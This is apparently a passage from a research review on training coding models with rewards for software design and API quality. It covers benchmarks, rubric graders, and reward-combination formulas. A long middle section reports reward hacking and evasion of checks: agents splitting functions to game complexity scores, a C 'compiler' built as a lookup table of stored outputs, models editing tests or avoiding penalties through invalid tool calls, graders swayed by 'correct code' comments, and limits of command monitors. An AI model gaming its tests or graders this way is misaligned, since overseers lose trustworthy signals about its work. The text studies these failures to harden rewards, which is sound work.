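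The study shows that tests miss a lot, but it provides little evidence about architecture because the original patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. The 68 percent figure also shows how noisy a single review is. People are also too slow to supply the reward themselves, since a training run with 1,000 tasks and eight attempts at each would give them 8,000 patches to read.

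### FrontierCode

Maintainers can instead write down their standards once, so that programs and models can apply them to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition built this way and released in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent must work out the rest from the code and the project's guidelines.

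| What the grader checks | How |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hidden tests run on the agent's code. |
| Behaviour, where good solutions can differ | A language model first adapts the tests or the application code to details such as function names, and then the tests run. |
| Regressions, build and style | The project's own commands must finish without an error. |
| The agent's own tests | They run on the original code, where they have to fail. |
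| Scope | Limits apply to which files the agent changed and by how many lines. A model sometimes also checks that a change stayed in one place, such as a single function. |
| Code quality | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion. |

The fourth check is a simple way to catch empty tests, such as a test for Excel export that passes on code with no Excel export.

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning a maintainer would refuse a patch that fails it, or a non-blocker, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For example, if the blockers have a total weight of 6 and the non-blockers 4, a patch that meets every blocker and non-blockers with a total weight of 1 scores 0.7.

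One task shows what a criterion of this kind can detect. In `jsonschema`, a C++ project, the agent has to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings to the standard error stream with the right prefix, and then use it throughout the code. Some warnings run over several lines. This simplified example shows two ways to print them:

```cpp
// The whole message goes through the helper
LOG_WARNING() << "This file has no header.\n"
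              << "Using default column names.\n";

// Only the first line does
LOG_WARNING() << "This file has no header.\n";
std::cerr     << "Using default column names.\n";
```

Both print the same text, so testing the output can't distinguish them. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version, which assumes that `LOG_WARNING` and `std::cerr` will always write to the same place. If somebody later sends warnings to a log file, the first line of each message will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. In Parnas's terms, code outside the function now depends on a decision the function was supposed to hide, namely where warnings go, and the maintainer made this a blocker.

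At launch, Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks at 13.4 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. On all 150 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 percent.

The current version is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the end of October. It covers 55 percent more repositories and has 43 percent more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 67 percent more files and 89 percent more lines than those in version 1.1. Some of the new criteria test thoroughness, for example whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in a similar piece of code nearby. These are some of the scores at each model's best effort setting:

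| Model | Version 2.0 (%) | Version 1.1 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

Models that scored similarly on the old version have widely different scores on the new one. The 1.1 scores are for its 100 hardest tasks, on which Opus 4.8 scored 34.3 percent at launch. Models therefore seem to have improved considerably since June, although the comparison is inexact because the benchmark was revised. For example, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, this version gives zero to runs that looked up a solution online.

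SWE-2 scores about 6 points higher than Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained it from, on both versions. Cognition also made the benchmark, and the score mixes correctness with quality, so the gain doesn't show that design improved.

Of the graders described here, FrontierCode's comes closest to judging design. But a maintainer's judgement that a shortcut will cause trouble is a prediction, and nobody has published a test of whether patches with high FrontierCode scores are easier to extend. Good code is also hard to recognise. In 80 percent of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers found edge cases that the merged code had missed. A reward for resembling the merged patch, as in SWE-RL, would teach a model to miss the same edge cases.

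### Compression

Another approach is to grade a library of shared functions by the total amount of code, which requires no list of good habits. If several programs do similar things, a well-designed library makes all of them shorter, so the total measures how well the library captures what the programs have in common.

Suppose a company has $n$ export scripts of 120 lines each, and 80 of those lines are the same in every script. Moving them into a library leaves 40 lines per script, plus 2 to call the library. The totals are

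$$\text{separate} = 120n \qquad \text{with library} = 80 + 42n$$

With five scripts, the library cuts the total from 600 lines to 290. With one script, it adds 2 lines. So this measure doesn't reward a library that only one program uses.

Counting lines or tokens has an obvious flaw, which is that the shortest program is often unreadable. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) sets a model the task of turning several programs into a shared library and shorter versions of the originals, and measures the result by its minimum description length instead. This is the number of bits needed to write the code down when likely code gets a short description and unlikely code a long one. If $L$ is the library, $\rho'_n$ the rewritten version of program $n$, and $p$ the probability of a piece of code, for example according to a language model, the length is

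$$-\log_2 p(L) - \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 p(\rho'_n \mid L)$$

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 takes 6. Forty predictable tokens at 1 bit each therefore take 40 bits, while 15 tokens of obscure code at 6 bits each take 90. The rewritten programs must also pass at least as many tests as the originals, or the model could lower its bit count by deleting features.

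This would work well against duplication such as the repeated option branches in `forge`. But there is no natural point to stop adding shared components. *Software Libraries and Their Reuse* proves, under certain assumptions about the programs people write, that no finite library can achieve the best possible compression, because another component would always make some programs shorter.

The bigger problem is that compression rewards sharing code whether or not the shared parts belong together. The line that CSV and HTML share in the one-function exporter shortens the program but causes the trouble with Excel. The modular version is longer, so it would score worse. A fairer test would have the agent write the library for some programs, then measure how much it shortens others the agent hadn't seen. This is close to rewarding later changes and has most of the same drawbacks.

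### Small patches and necessary restructuring

Cosine rewards minimal patches, Scale AI's rubrics penalise broad refactors, and FrontierCode checks that a patch avoids unnecessary refactors. These rules make sense because small changes are easier to review and less likely to break something, but they can also penalise the work that the exporter needs.

Here is a made-up rubric for the Excel request, in the style of Raghavendra and colleagues. Both patches pass all the tests.

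| Criterion | Weight | Special case | Separate modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers stay numbers in the Excel file | 3 | yes | yes |
| All existing options work with Excel | 3 | yes | yes |
| The edit stays inside the `export` function | 2 | yes | no |
| The patch doesn't reorganise the existing formats | 2 | yes | no |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.60** |

The design that is better for later changes scores below 0.7, the researchers' threshold for accepting a patch. If we add a criterion with weight 3, that the next format shouldn't require edits to the existing ones, the special case still scores higher, with 10/13 (0.77) to the other design's 9/13 (0.69). The order reverses only when that criterion replaces the two about scope, which gives the special case 0.67 and the other design 1.00.

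So the result depends on who writes the rubric and what they expect to happen next. A maintainer who thinks the exporter is overdue for reorganisation can require it, and FrontierCode sets scope limits separately for each task. A model that writes rubrics from a single issue has little reason to require reorganisation, since the issue is only a request for Excel export.

A grader that looks at one patch at a time also can't easily detect when a design is gradually getting worse. Each addition to the `main` function of `forge` might have passed as a reasonable small edit. Grading the whole codebase after several requests would show how much the function had grown. Trainers could also include restructuring tasks, let the model change any number of files, and use the existing tests to check that nothing broke.

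Even if the chains of tasks from the previous section are too expensive to train on, trainers could use them to test the rubric. They could compare pairs of working patches by the later changes built on them, see which criteria predict the better result, and drop those that predict nothing or favor the worse patch. With effects as small as those in SWE-Maintain, this would take hundreds of pairs per criterion, but trainers would only have to do it once for each kind of project.

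### Combining correctness and quality

Once there is a quality grade, it has to go into the same reward as the tests. Let $T$ be the share of tests a patch passes and $Q$ its quality from 0 to 1. The simplest reward is a weighted sum such as

$$R = 0.7\,T + 0.3\,Q$$

A second option is a gate, which gives $0.7 + 0.3Q$ if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The third uses SWE-RM's formula with $Q$ in place of the reward model's score, so a patch gets $1 + Q$ if it passes and $Q$ if it doesn't.

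| Patch | $T$ | $Q$ | Weighted sum | Gate | SWE-RM's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, well designed | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.9 |
| Works, badly designed | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| Fails one test in ten, well designed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Fails one test in ten, badly designed | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.2 |

With the weighted sum, a tidy patch that doesn't work scores higher than a messy one that does. The other two rewards prevent this. SWE-RM's formula still gives different rewards to different failed patches, which makes sense when the score estimates how close they are to working. When the score measures design, those differences teach the model to tidy code that doesn't work, so the gate is safer. Masud and colleagues describe a similar rule in Posterior-GRPO, a method that rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code works.

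The weight on quality also has to make up for the risk of restructuring. In an earlier example, the special case passed in 90 percent of attempts and the reorganisation in 80 percent. Suppose their quality grades are 0.2 and 0.9, and quality makes up a share $\lambda$ of the reward for a passing patch. The average rewards are

$$0.9\,(1 - 0.8\lambda) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8\,(1 - 0.1\lambda)$$

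The reorganisation comes out ahead once $\lambda$ is above about 0.16. At 0.3, the averages are 0.68 and 0.78.

In GRPO, the effect depends on the rest of the group. Suppose that two of eight attempts work and are well designed, three work but are badly designed, and three fail. With tests alone, all five working attempts get an advantage of +0.77. With the gate, the well-designed attempts get +1.06, the badly designed ones get +0.56, and the failures get −1.27. Training still favors badly designed code that works over code that fails, but it reinforces well-designed code more strongly.

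If all eight attempts pass the tests, only the quality score affects their advantages. With four good designs and four bad ones, the advantages are +1 and −1 however small the weight on quality, as with the tiny length penalty in the earlier example. This is useful because the model would learn nothing from these attempts if only the tests were rewarded. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies grading errors just as much. If all eight patches are equally good and the grader happens to give four of them 0.65 and four 0.60, the advantages are again +1 and −1.

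Leaving out the division, as Cursor does, largely solves this. The real difference in quality then produces advantages of ±0.105, while the grading error produces only ±0.0075. Averaging several grades for each patch would further shrink the random part of the error, but it wouldn't help if the grader consistently scores the worse design higher.

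## Finding and closing the ways a design reward can be gamed

Training can exploit any consistent error in a grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a model grader's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality, $B$ is bias, such as a preference for long answers, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Reward gaming means that training raises $B$ while the real quality stays flat or falls. Rewards that a program computes can have a bias too, and erosion is an easy one to exploit.

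### Lowering erosion without improving the design

Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 24, and ten small functions with 9 lines and a complexity of 3 each. Their masses are 24 × √100 = 240 and 3 × √9 = 9, so erosion is

$$\frac{240}{240 + 10 \times 9} \approx 0.73$$

An agent that loses reward for erosion can cut the large function in two places:

```python
def export_1(s):
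    ...                  # first third of the old function
    return export_2(s)

def export_2(s):
    ...                  # second third
    return export_3(s)

def export_3(s):
    ...                  # last third
```

The old function had 23 decision points. The pieces have 8, 8 and 7, which gives them complexities of 9, 9 and 8. No function is above 10 any more, so erosion falls to 0. But `s` is a dictionary that holds all the old function's variables. Each piece can depend on anything an earlier piece did, so a programmer who wants to change one piece still has to read all three.

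A different formula doesn't help much. With a lower cut-off, the agent makes more cuts. With no cut-off, the program's total mass still falls from 330 to about 242, because of the square root in the formula. The agent could also leave the large function alone and add 30 useless small ones, which would lower erosion to 240/600, or 0.40. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of the measure, and all of them predicted later test results poorly. Erosion had a weak positive correlation with the next checkpoint's cost, but the number of lines predicted cost better.

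Checking what passes between the pieces is more useful. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, agents receive feedback to move each responsibility into a clearly named function "with explicit inputs and outputs". `export_2(s)` has neither a clear name nor explicit inputs.

Quality measures are easiest to game when they are the whole reward. Kadam describes a model that learned to write empty code or only comments, in which quality checks could find no problems. The gate from the previous section prevents this because empty code fails the tests, but it doesn't prevent the three-way split, which passes them all.

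### Failures by reward type

| What earns the reward | How an agent can game it | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | It edits the tests or recognises their inputs | The code fails on new inputs |
| Low complexity | It cuts functions at arbitrary points | Changing one piece means reading the others |
| A model's approval | It adds comments and structure for show | Graders from outside the training disagree |
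| Small patches | It works around a problem that needs restructuring | Patches stay small while the largest functions grow |
| Easy later changes | It prepares for changes that never come | Solutions to simple one-off tasks get longer |
| A second agent's success | It writes code that suits only that agent | Other agents find the code no easier to change |

The fifth failure can come from a perfectly accurate reward on an unrepresentative set of tasks. Suppose a share $q$ of programs like the exporter get five changes and the rest get none. With the hours from the earlier example, the average costs are

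$$\text{careful} = 6 + 5q \qquad \text{quick} = 2 + 15q$$

so the careful design pays off only if $q$ is above 0.4. If every training task has five changes, the agent learns to build the careful version every time. For users whose programs change only 20 percent of the time, that costs 7 hours on average instead of 5. To detect this, trainers can keep some tasks without later changes and compare the length of the agent's solutions with simple reference solutions. There is already some over-engineering to compare with. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), two model graders examined agents' patches that were longer than the developers' and found over-engineering in about 10 percent, and changes beyond the scope of the task in 50 to 65 percent.

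A reward for small patches can strengthen models' existing habit of fixing a defect locally without taking the project's wider structure into account. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) found this habit in models' patches, and most of the patches' maintainability problems were circular imports, where files depend on each other in a loop. A single line can create a circular import, so a limit on patch size won't catch it.

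An agent might write code that suits only the second agent, though this is so far only a prediction. For instance, it might leave long notes for its successor instead of dividing the code well. Notes can be useful, so trainers need the held-out agent suggested earlier to test whether they help agents other than the successor.

### Writing for a model grader

*The Verification Horizon*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes this failure in RL for building web pages. When the grader judged the source code and screenshots, the model learned to write more and more CSS and JavaScript, which raised its score. With a grader that clicked through the running page, the code's length stayed stable and test scores were higher. But a design grader also has to read the code.

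Superficial features of code can change a grader's verdict. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked models to judge correct and incorrect solutions to 200 problems in each of five languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 19 percent of the incorrect Python programs. When the researchers put the comment "correct code" at the top, it accepted 35 percent. Asking graders to write test cases first didn't remove such effects. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed only the grader's instructions. Adding distracting text cut one GPT-based grader's accuracy at comparing unit tests from 77 to 63 percent.

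Newer graders may err more towards strictness. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. The paper also cites an older grader that required unnecessary error handling. Using that grader as a reward would train models in the defensive habits that people already complain about.

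These experiments measure a grader's errors on a fixed set of answers, but during RL the answers shift toward whatever the grader rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with one grader and checked it with a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 training steps, they measured what share of the rubric criteria the grader had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel models. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

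The most common mistake was giving credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. For example, if the criterion is "Each format has its own module, and no format depends on another", an agent could get credit for creating the modules even if they all call the same text conversion. Splitting the criterion in two is safer.

A stronger grader couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original model, because the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A code rubric that gives points for documentation, tests and interfaces could similarly lead a model to add more of each, even where they aren't needed.

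*Rubric Dropout* (2026), also from work in medicine and science, offers a partial remedy that adds little overhead. At each training step, the method leaves out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria, the same ones for every attempt at a task. This makes it harder for the model to specialise in the criteria that are easiest to game, but it doesn't make up for criteria missing from the original rubric.

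### Passing tests without doing the task

An agent can pass tests by building the wrong thing, as Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, show with 30 large programming tasks. The agent can run one set of tests, which check features individually. A hidden set checks the same features in combination. The researchers measure gaming as the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

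In the most extreme case, the task was to write a C compiler. The agent, OpenAI's Codex, compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" just looked up each program and produced the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

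Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that didn't work together. One SQL database had separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, but no shared record of which columns existed. It passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Tests can detect this kind of design failure, which resembles the region filter missing from the Excel export. But tests that combine features are also harder, so part of $\Delta$ measures difficulty rather than gaming.

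At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points with every tenfold increase in program size. Showing the agent combined tests reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points for the database but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler. The main agents used GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, so the figures date from early 2026.

Existing training tasks also accept wrong solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models try to write patches that passed the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the issues. Rajan then ran each patch alongside the developers' fix to compare their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22 percent of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58 percent. One patch skipped the fix only when two particular test functions called the code.

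These attackers could see the tests and part of the correct fix, which an agent in training normally can't. So Rajan also checked 873 successful runs that had been used to train an open coding agent. In 19 percent, the patch behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the issue. A model reviewer judged most of these differences harmless, but it judged 6.9 percent of all the patches to be wrong. At that rate, about one in fifteen rewarded examples trains the model on a wrong fix, even without deliberate gaming.

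Researchers can find out whether an agent will cheat by giving it a task it can't solve honestly. ImpossibleBench, which *Truthgate* (2026) describes and builds on, changes the tests so that no honest solution passes. Leading models often passed anyway, for example by editing the tests or redefining what it means for two values to be equal.

In *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to measure the effect of training. They swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests and counted how often a model changed its program to pass a wrong test. For Qwen3 8B, RL raised the count from 229 to 855. When the training also included swapped tests, with the reward still based on correct hidden tests, the count was only 85. Some of these changes reflect misplaced trust rather than cheating, since the model had seen only correct tests in training. But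 the remedy takes little extra work, and it could be adapted to design training by including some misleading quality feedback.

A model that judges solutions can also catch such behaviour. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), one was highly effective at spotting clear cases of gaming, and hidden tests added little. But those tasks were short programming problems. In SpecBench's larger systems, much of the trouble came from how features combined, which is easier to find by running the code.

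### What Composer learned from its users

Cursor trains its coding model Composer partly on how real users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that Cursor turns these responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. It also describes two ways Composer gamed the reward.

A coding model reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which must follow a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which its model, Composer, made an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. This can happen even if invalid calls are never rewarded. Training makes ordinary failures less likely but doesn't discourage invalid calls, so they make up a growing share of what the model does on hard tasks. Cursor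 fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. DeepSWE's training excluded runs that ran out of time or steps, which could in principle let a model avoid the penalty for failing by running out the limit.

The second problem was that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and code it didn't write couldn't lower the reward. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. A design reward could likewise lead a model to avoid risky restructuring.

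Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated grader because they are trying to get something done. That is plausible for broken tool calls. But a poor design may cause no trouble for months, and Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, so this feedback may miss it.

Training tasks can also contain the answer by accident. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which an agent has to rebuild a feature removed from a project. In one task, the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an API. This would be especially harmful in training on API design, because the agent would get credit for a design it had copied.

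### Hardening a grader

Cognition has published the most detailed procedure for finding such gaps before training. Teo and colleagues call it reward hardening, and for SWE-1.5 it meant that experts tried to get round the graders. Several rounds exposed many gaps in ordinary tests and significantly reduced the number of bad solutions that passed, though they describe these results as early. Lu and colleagues give the fuller version that Cognition used for FrontierCode:

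1. The task's author uses tests for whatever a program can check reliably, leaves qualities such as readability to a model grader, and writes down the reason for each criterion.
2. The author plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with wrong or incomplete work. Cognition's Devin also looks for ways to cheat.
3. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the grader is too rigid.
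4. The author writes four different solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100 percent, and checks that the grader separates them.
5. An experienced reviewer and then a Cognition researcher go through the task and can send it back at any stage. Researchers also solve a random sample of the tasks themselves.

For the exporter's Excel request, the four solutions might be a special case that ignores the region filter, a special case that copies the filter, separate modules that still share the text conversion, and a clean modular version. Step 4 would reveal the flaw in the made-up rubric from the previous section, which gave a special case a higher score than separate modules. The three-way split belongs in step 2.

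Cognition reports 81 percent fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but its announcement uses that figure for wrongly accepted solutions in one place and for all errors in another. The announcement also doesn't show how much each step contributed to the reduction.

Step 2 finds only the tricks that somebody thinks of, and Rajan's results show that a stronger attacker finds more. Trainers should therefore repeat this step with the model they are training as it improves. Step 3 can't cover every good design, so a grader may accept one good alternative and reject another. Step 4 compares the grader with the author's taste, and the author may be wrong about which design will be easier to change.

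Changes to the grader need checking too. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block the wrong patches, 62 percent of the tests failed on the correct solution. A model judge also said a test would block a wrong patch in 61 cases that could be settled by running the code, and it was wrong in 30 of them. A new test should go into the grader only if it passes on the reference solution and fails on the bad one. A model-graded criterion should be checked in a similar way, by grading both solutions several times.

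More instructions don't always make a model grader better. In *The Verification Horizon*, an agent that graded whole repositories sometimes judged code without running it, repaired the code before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests. With rules against these habits, it picked the best solution on 67.4 percent of tasks, up from 57.9 percent. Even more detailed rules lowered that figure to 59.6 percent.

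### Checks during training

A grader that was sound before training can fail once the model has adapted to it, so trainers need evidence from outside the reward.

The easiest check to add is a set of held-out graders, which score samples of the model's work but never affect its training. They should come from different model families, and at least one should judge the code without the rubric, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues found what their rubric had missed. For a complexity penalty, a held-out measure could count the variables that functions share. Different models can still miss the same problems, so agreement between graders doesn't prove that the code is good.

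Human reviewers can catch some of what the models miss. As in METR's study of maintainers, they shouldn't know whether a patch comes from the trained model, an earlier version or a human developer. Detecting a fall in the acceptance rate from 50 to 40 percent takes about 385 patches from each version, by the formula for independent samples given earlier. Most teams could run a comparison of that size only a few times per training run. Reviewers can also only guess how well a patch will hold up over time.

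A monitor can check the agent's commands as well as its code. The Qwen team logged which files the agent opened, what it searched for and what it changed, and penalised suspicious steps such as looking up the original fix. Without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while honest passes fell. With it, the share of attempts that passed using a shortcut fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, averaged over three benchmarks, and honest passes rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent. But the team used the same monitor to label passes as honest, so a trick it missed would count as an honest pass. The team therefore had another agent look for new tricks after each stretch of training and added them to the monitor's list. Such a monitor is also little help against the three-way split, because the commands that produce the split look like ordinary refactoring.

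The most direct way to check a design reward is to see whether later changes get easier as the reward rises. At regular intervals, trainers can take first versions of programs that the current model wrote and that pass all the tests, have a held-out agent make several later changes to each, and compare the agent's success rate with its rate on earlier models' programs for the same tasks. If the reward keeps rising while the success rate stays flat or falls, the model is probably gaming the reward, and the trainers should go back to an earlier version of the model and fix the grader.

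With 200 independent runs and a success rate near 50 percent, each measurement has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a small decline can go unnoticed for a while. The check also covers only the kinds of change the trainers chose.

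## Testing whether the training carries over to architecture and API design

Suppose training has produced a model that divides exporters well, and nothing suggests that it is gaming the reward. It may have learned to design software, or it may only have learned what to do with exporters. To find out, trainers have to test it on work that differs from its training. What it learned could carry over

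- from the repositories it trained on to new ones
- from small programs to larger systems
- from short sequences of changes to longer ones
- from writing code to deciding how to divide a system and what its interfaces should look like

The evidence on whether the training carries over is good for new repositories but limited for larger systems. No published study appears to have compared a model before and after RL on longer sequences or on design decisions.

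### New repositories and larger systems

Mehta and colleagues ran the broadest test, using their training of Kimi K2.7 Code described earlier. They trained the model on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks, always in the same simple agent framework, then tested it on six benchmarks that share no tasks with the training data.

| Benchmark | Main difference from training | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
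|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Other repositories | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features, in 91 repositories and five languages | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Another agent framework | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer tasks, with internet access | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | The same, since it revises Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, up to 10 hours per attempt, another framework | 5.0 | 25.0 |

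SWE-Marathon is the only one of the six benchmarks that requires complete systems, and experts estimate that some of its tasks would take a person up to 400 hours. But it has just 20 tasks, and the number solved rose from one to five. If RL had made no difference, four changed results would still all favour the same model one time in eight. The evidence for transfer is stronger when benchmarks are combined. On the three independent task sets released after the researchers had collected their training data, the combined gain is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004).

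What carried over seems to be thoroughness. The original model's median failed run on DeepSWE already passed 86 percent of the tests for the new feature, and Mehta and colleagues conclude that training mostly taught it to finish the job. An earlier project by the same group supports this. They trained a model on long office tasks with no software engineering at all, and its SWE-Bench Pro score rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. An agent that forgets fewer requirements will score higher on a large system however it divides the code, so none of these gains is evidence of better design. (The researchers work at Surge AI, which builds training tasks like these.)

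The choice of training tasks also affects how widely the gains transfer. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* reports that more varied RL tasks steadily improved several coding skills. The Qwen team included several programming languages so that the model would learn how each one handles types and errors. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) warns that a gain on one coding task may not transfer even to related ones.

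Public repositories are a weak test of how a model handles unfamiliar code because it may have seen them before. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses private codebases licensed from companies. In one task, an invoicing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some charge none. The agent has to work out which treatment each business needs from the code and the connected services. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score on the benchmark, 38.8 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8 percent. The benchmark has only ten tasks, each run eight times per model, so the order of the models is uncertain. The score for the invoicing task measures whether the billing works, with no separate mark for where the agent put the tax rules.

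### Longer sequences of changes

A model trained on sequences of four requests might learn to reorganise its code after the second one because that timing earned reward in training. In a sequence of sixteen, it would need to reorganise several times, whenever the code needed it. The simplest test is to train on sequences of four and test on sequences of eight and sixteen. SWE-Maintain's three-task sequences are too short for this, and SWE-Marathon's tasks take hours but their requirements stay the same throughout.

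### Benchmarks of API design and architecture

*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring API design directly. Orlanski also led the work on SlopCodeBench. The paper's benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, has 15 tasks in four languages. In each task, an agent gets a list of what a library must be able to do and two or three examples of programs that will use it. The agent then has four hours to design the interface and write the library. Afterwards, three weaker agents use the library to solve programming problems, of which there are 242 across the 15 tasks.

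The score rewards programs that work and are short. If $q$ is the share of tests a program passes, the score is

$$q^2 \times \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m} \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{reference}}}{m_{\text{program}}},\ 1\right)$$

where $m$ stands for four measures of size and complexity, and the reference is an expert's program written with a well-known human library. A program that passes every test but is twice the reference's size on all four measures scores 0.5. One that matches the reference's size but passes only 80 percent of the tests scores 0.64. The table shows averages, multiplied by 100.

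| Who wrote the library | Score | Tests passed (%) | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6 | 64.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.5 | 86.1 | 62.7 |
| Human developers | 46.6 | 85.4 | 61.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7 | 58.7 |
| No library | 34.4 | 86.4 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9 | 42.0 |

Programs pass about the same number of tests whichever of these libraries they use, and programs written without a library pass as many as those written with the best one. The libraries differ almost entirely in how much code their users had to write. Some libraries scored below having no library. This happened most often in Haskell, in about 70 percent of the pairings of a model and a task, which suggests that design skill transfers unevenly between languages.

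Opus 5.5 beat the human library by 2.3 points, but it had probably seen that library. In 11 of the 15 tasks, the agents reproduced the main ideas of the human version. For parsing command-line options in Rust, for example, Astra and Fable copied the longer of the `clap` library's two styles of use. A test of design should therefore include problems for which no famous library exists. Copying can still be sensible, because a user who knows the original will find the copy familiar. One of the three user agents, GPT-5.6 Luna, searched libraries for the function names it expected and missed features it didn't search for.

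Orlanski and colleagues also examined 810 programs that were longer than they needed to be. In 64 percent, the library had roughly the right feature, but it was too rigid to adapt or took too much code to use. The library lacked anything close to the feature in only 14 percent. In another experiment, they told Astra that only coding agents would use its library. They had it sketch programs for those users before designing the interface and then test the design on other agents. Astra's score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, while the cost of writing a library rose from $4.51 to $8.24.

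The three user agents agreed on the three best designers and on the worst, and none of them favoured models from its own family. These results give some support to rewarding a design by a second agent's success with it. The benchmark's main limitation is that nobody changes the libraries after their release, so it can't test whether a good interface still works well as its library changes.

In *The Perfection Paradox*, Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues (2026) had sixteen experienced API designers rate three API designs for a children's social network without knowing who had made them. Two were by professional engineers and one was by GPT-4o, an older model that the researchers had trained further on Google's API design rules. The model's design had the highest average rating on 10 of 11 qualities. It scored 3.19 out of 5 for meeting the requirements, while the human designs scored 2.00 and 2.31.

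Yet it gave parents no way to block a category of content or limit which accounts their children could follow. The requirements asked for "parental monitoring" without listing those features. One expert also objected that it handled likes and comments the same way, though a busy site can tolerate a delayed like count more easily than a missing comment. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the design's polish made such problems harder to notice. They also report that only 3 of the 16 experts identified the model's design, and call this significantly worse than chance. But if the experts had guessed at random among the three designs, 3 or fewer would have been right about one time in six. A more important limitation is that the experts only read the designs, and nobody wrote a program with them.

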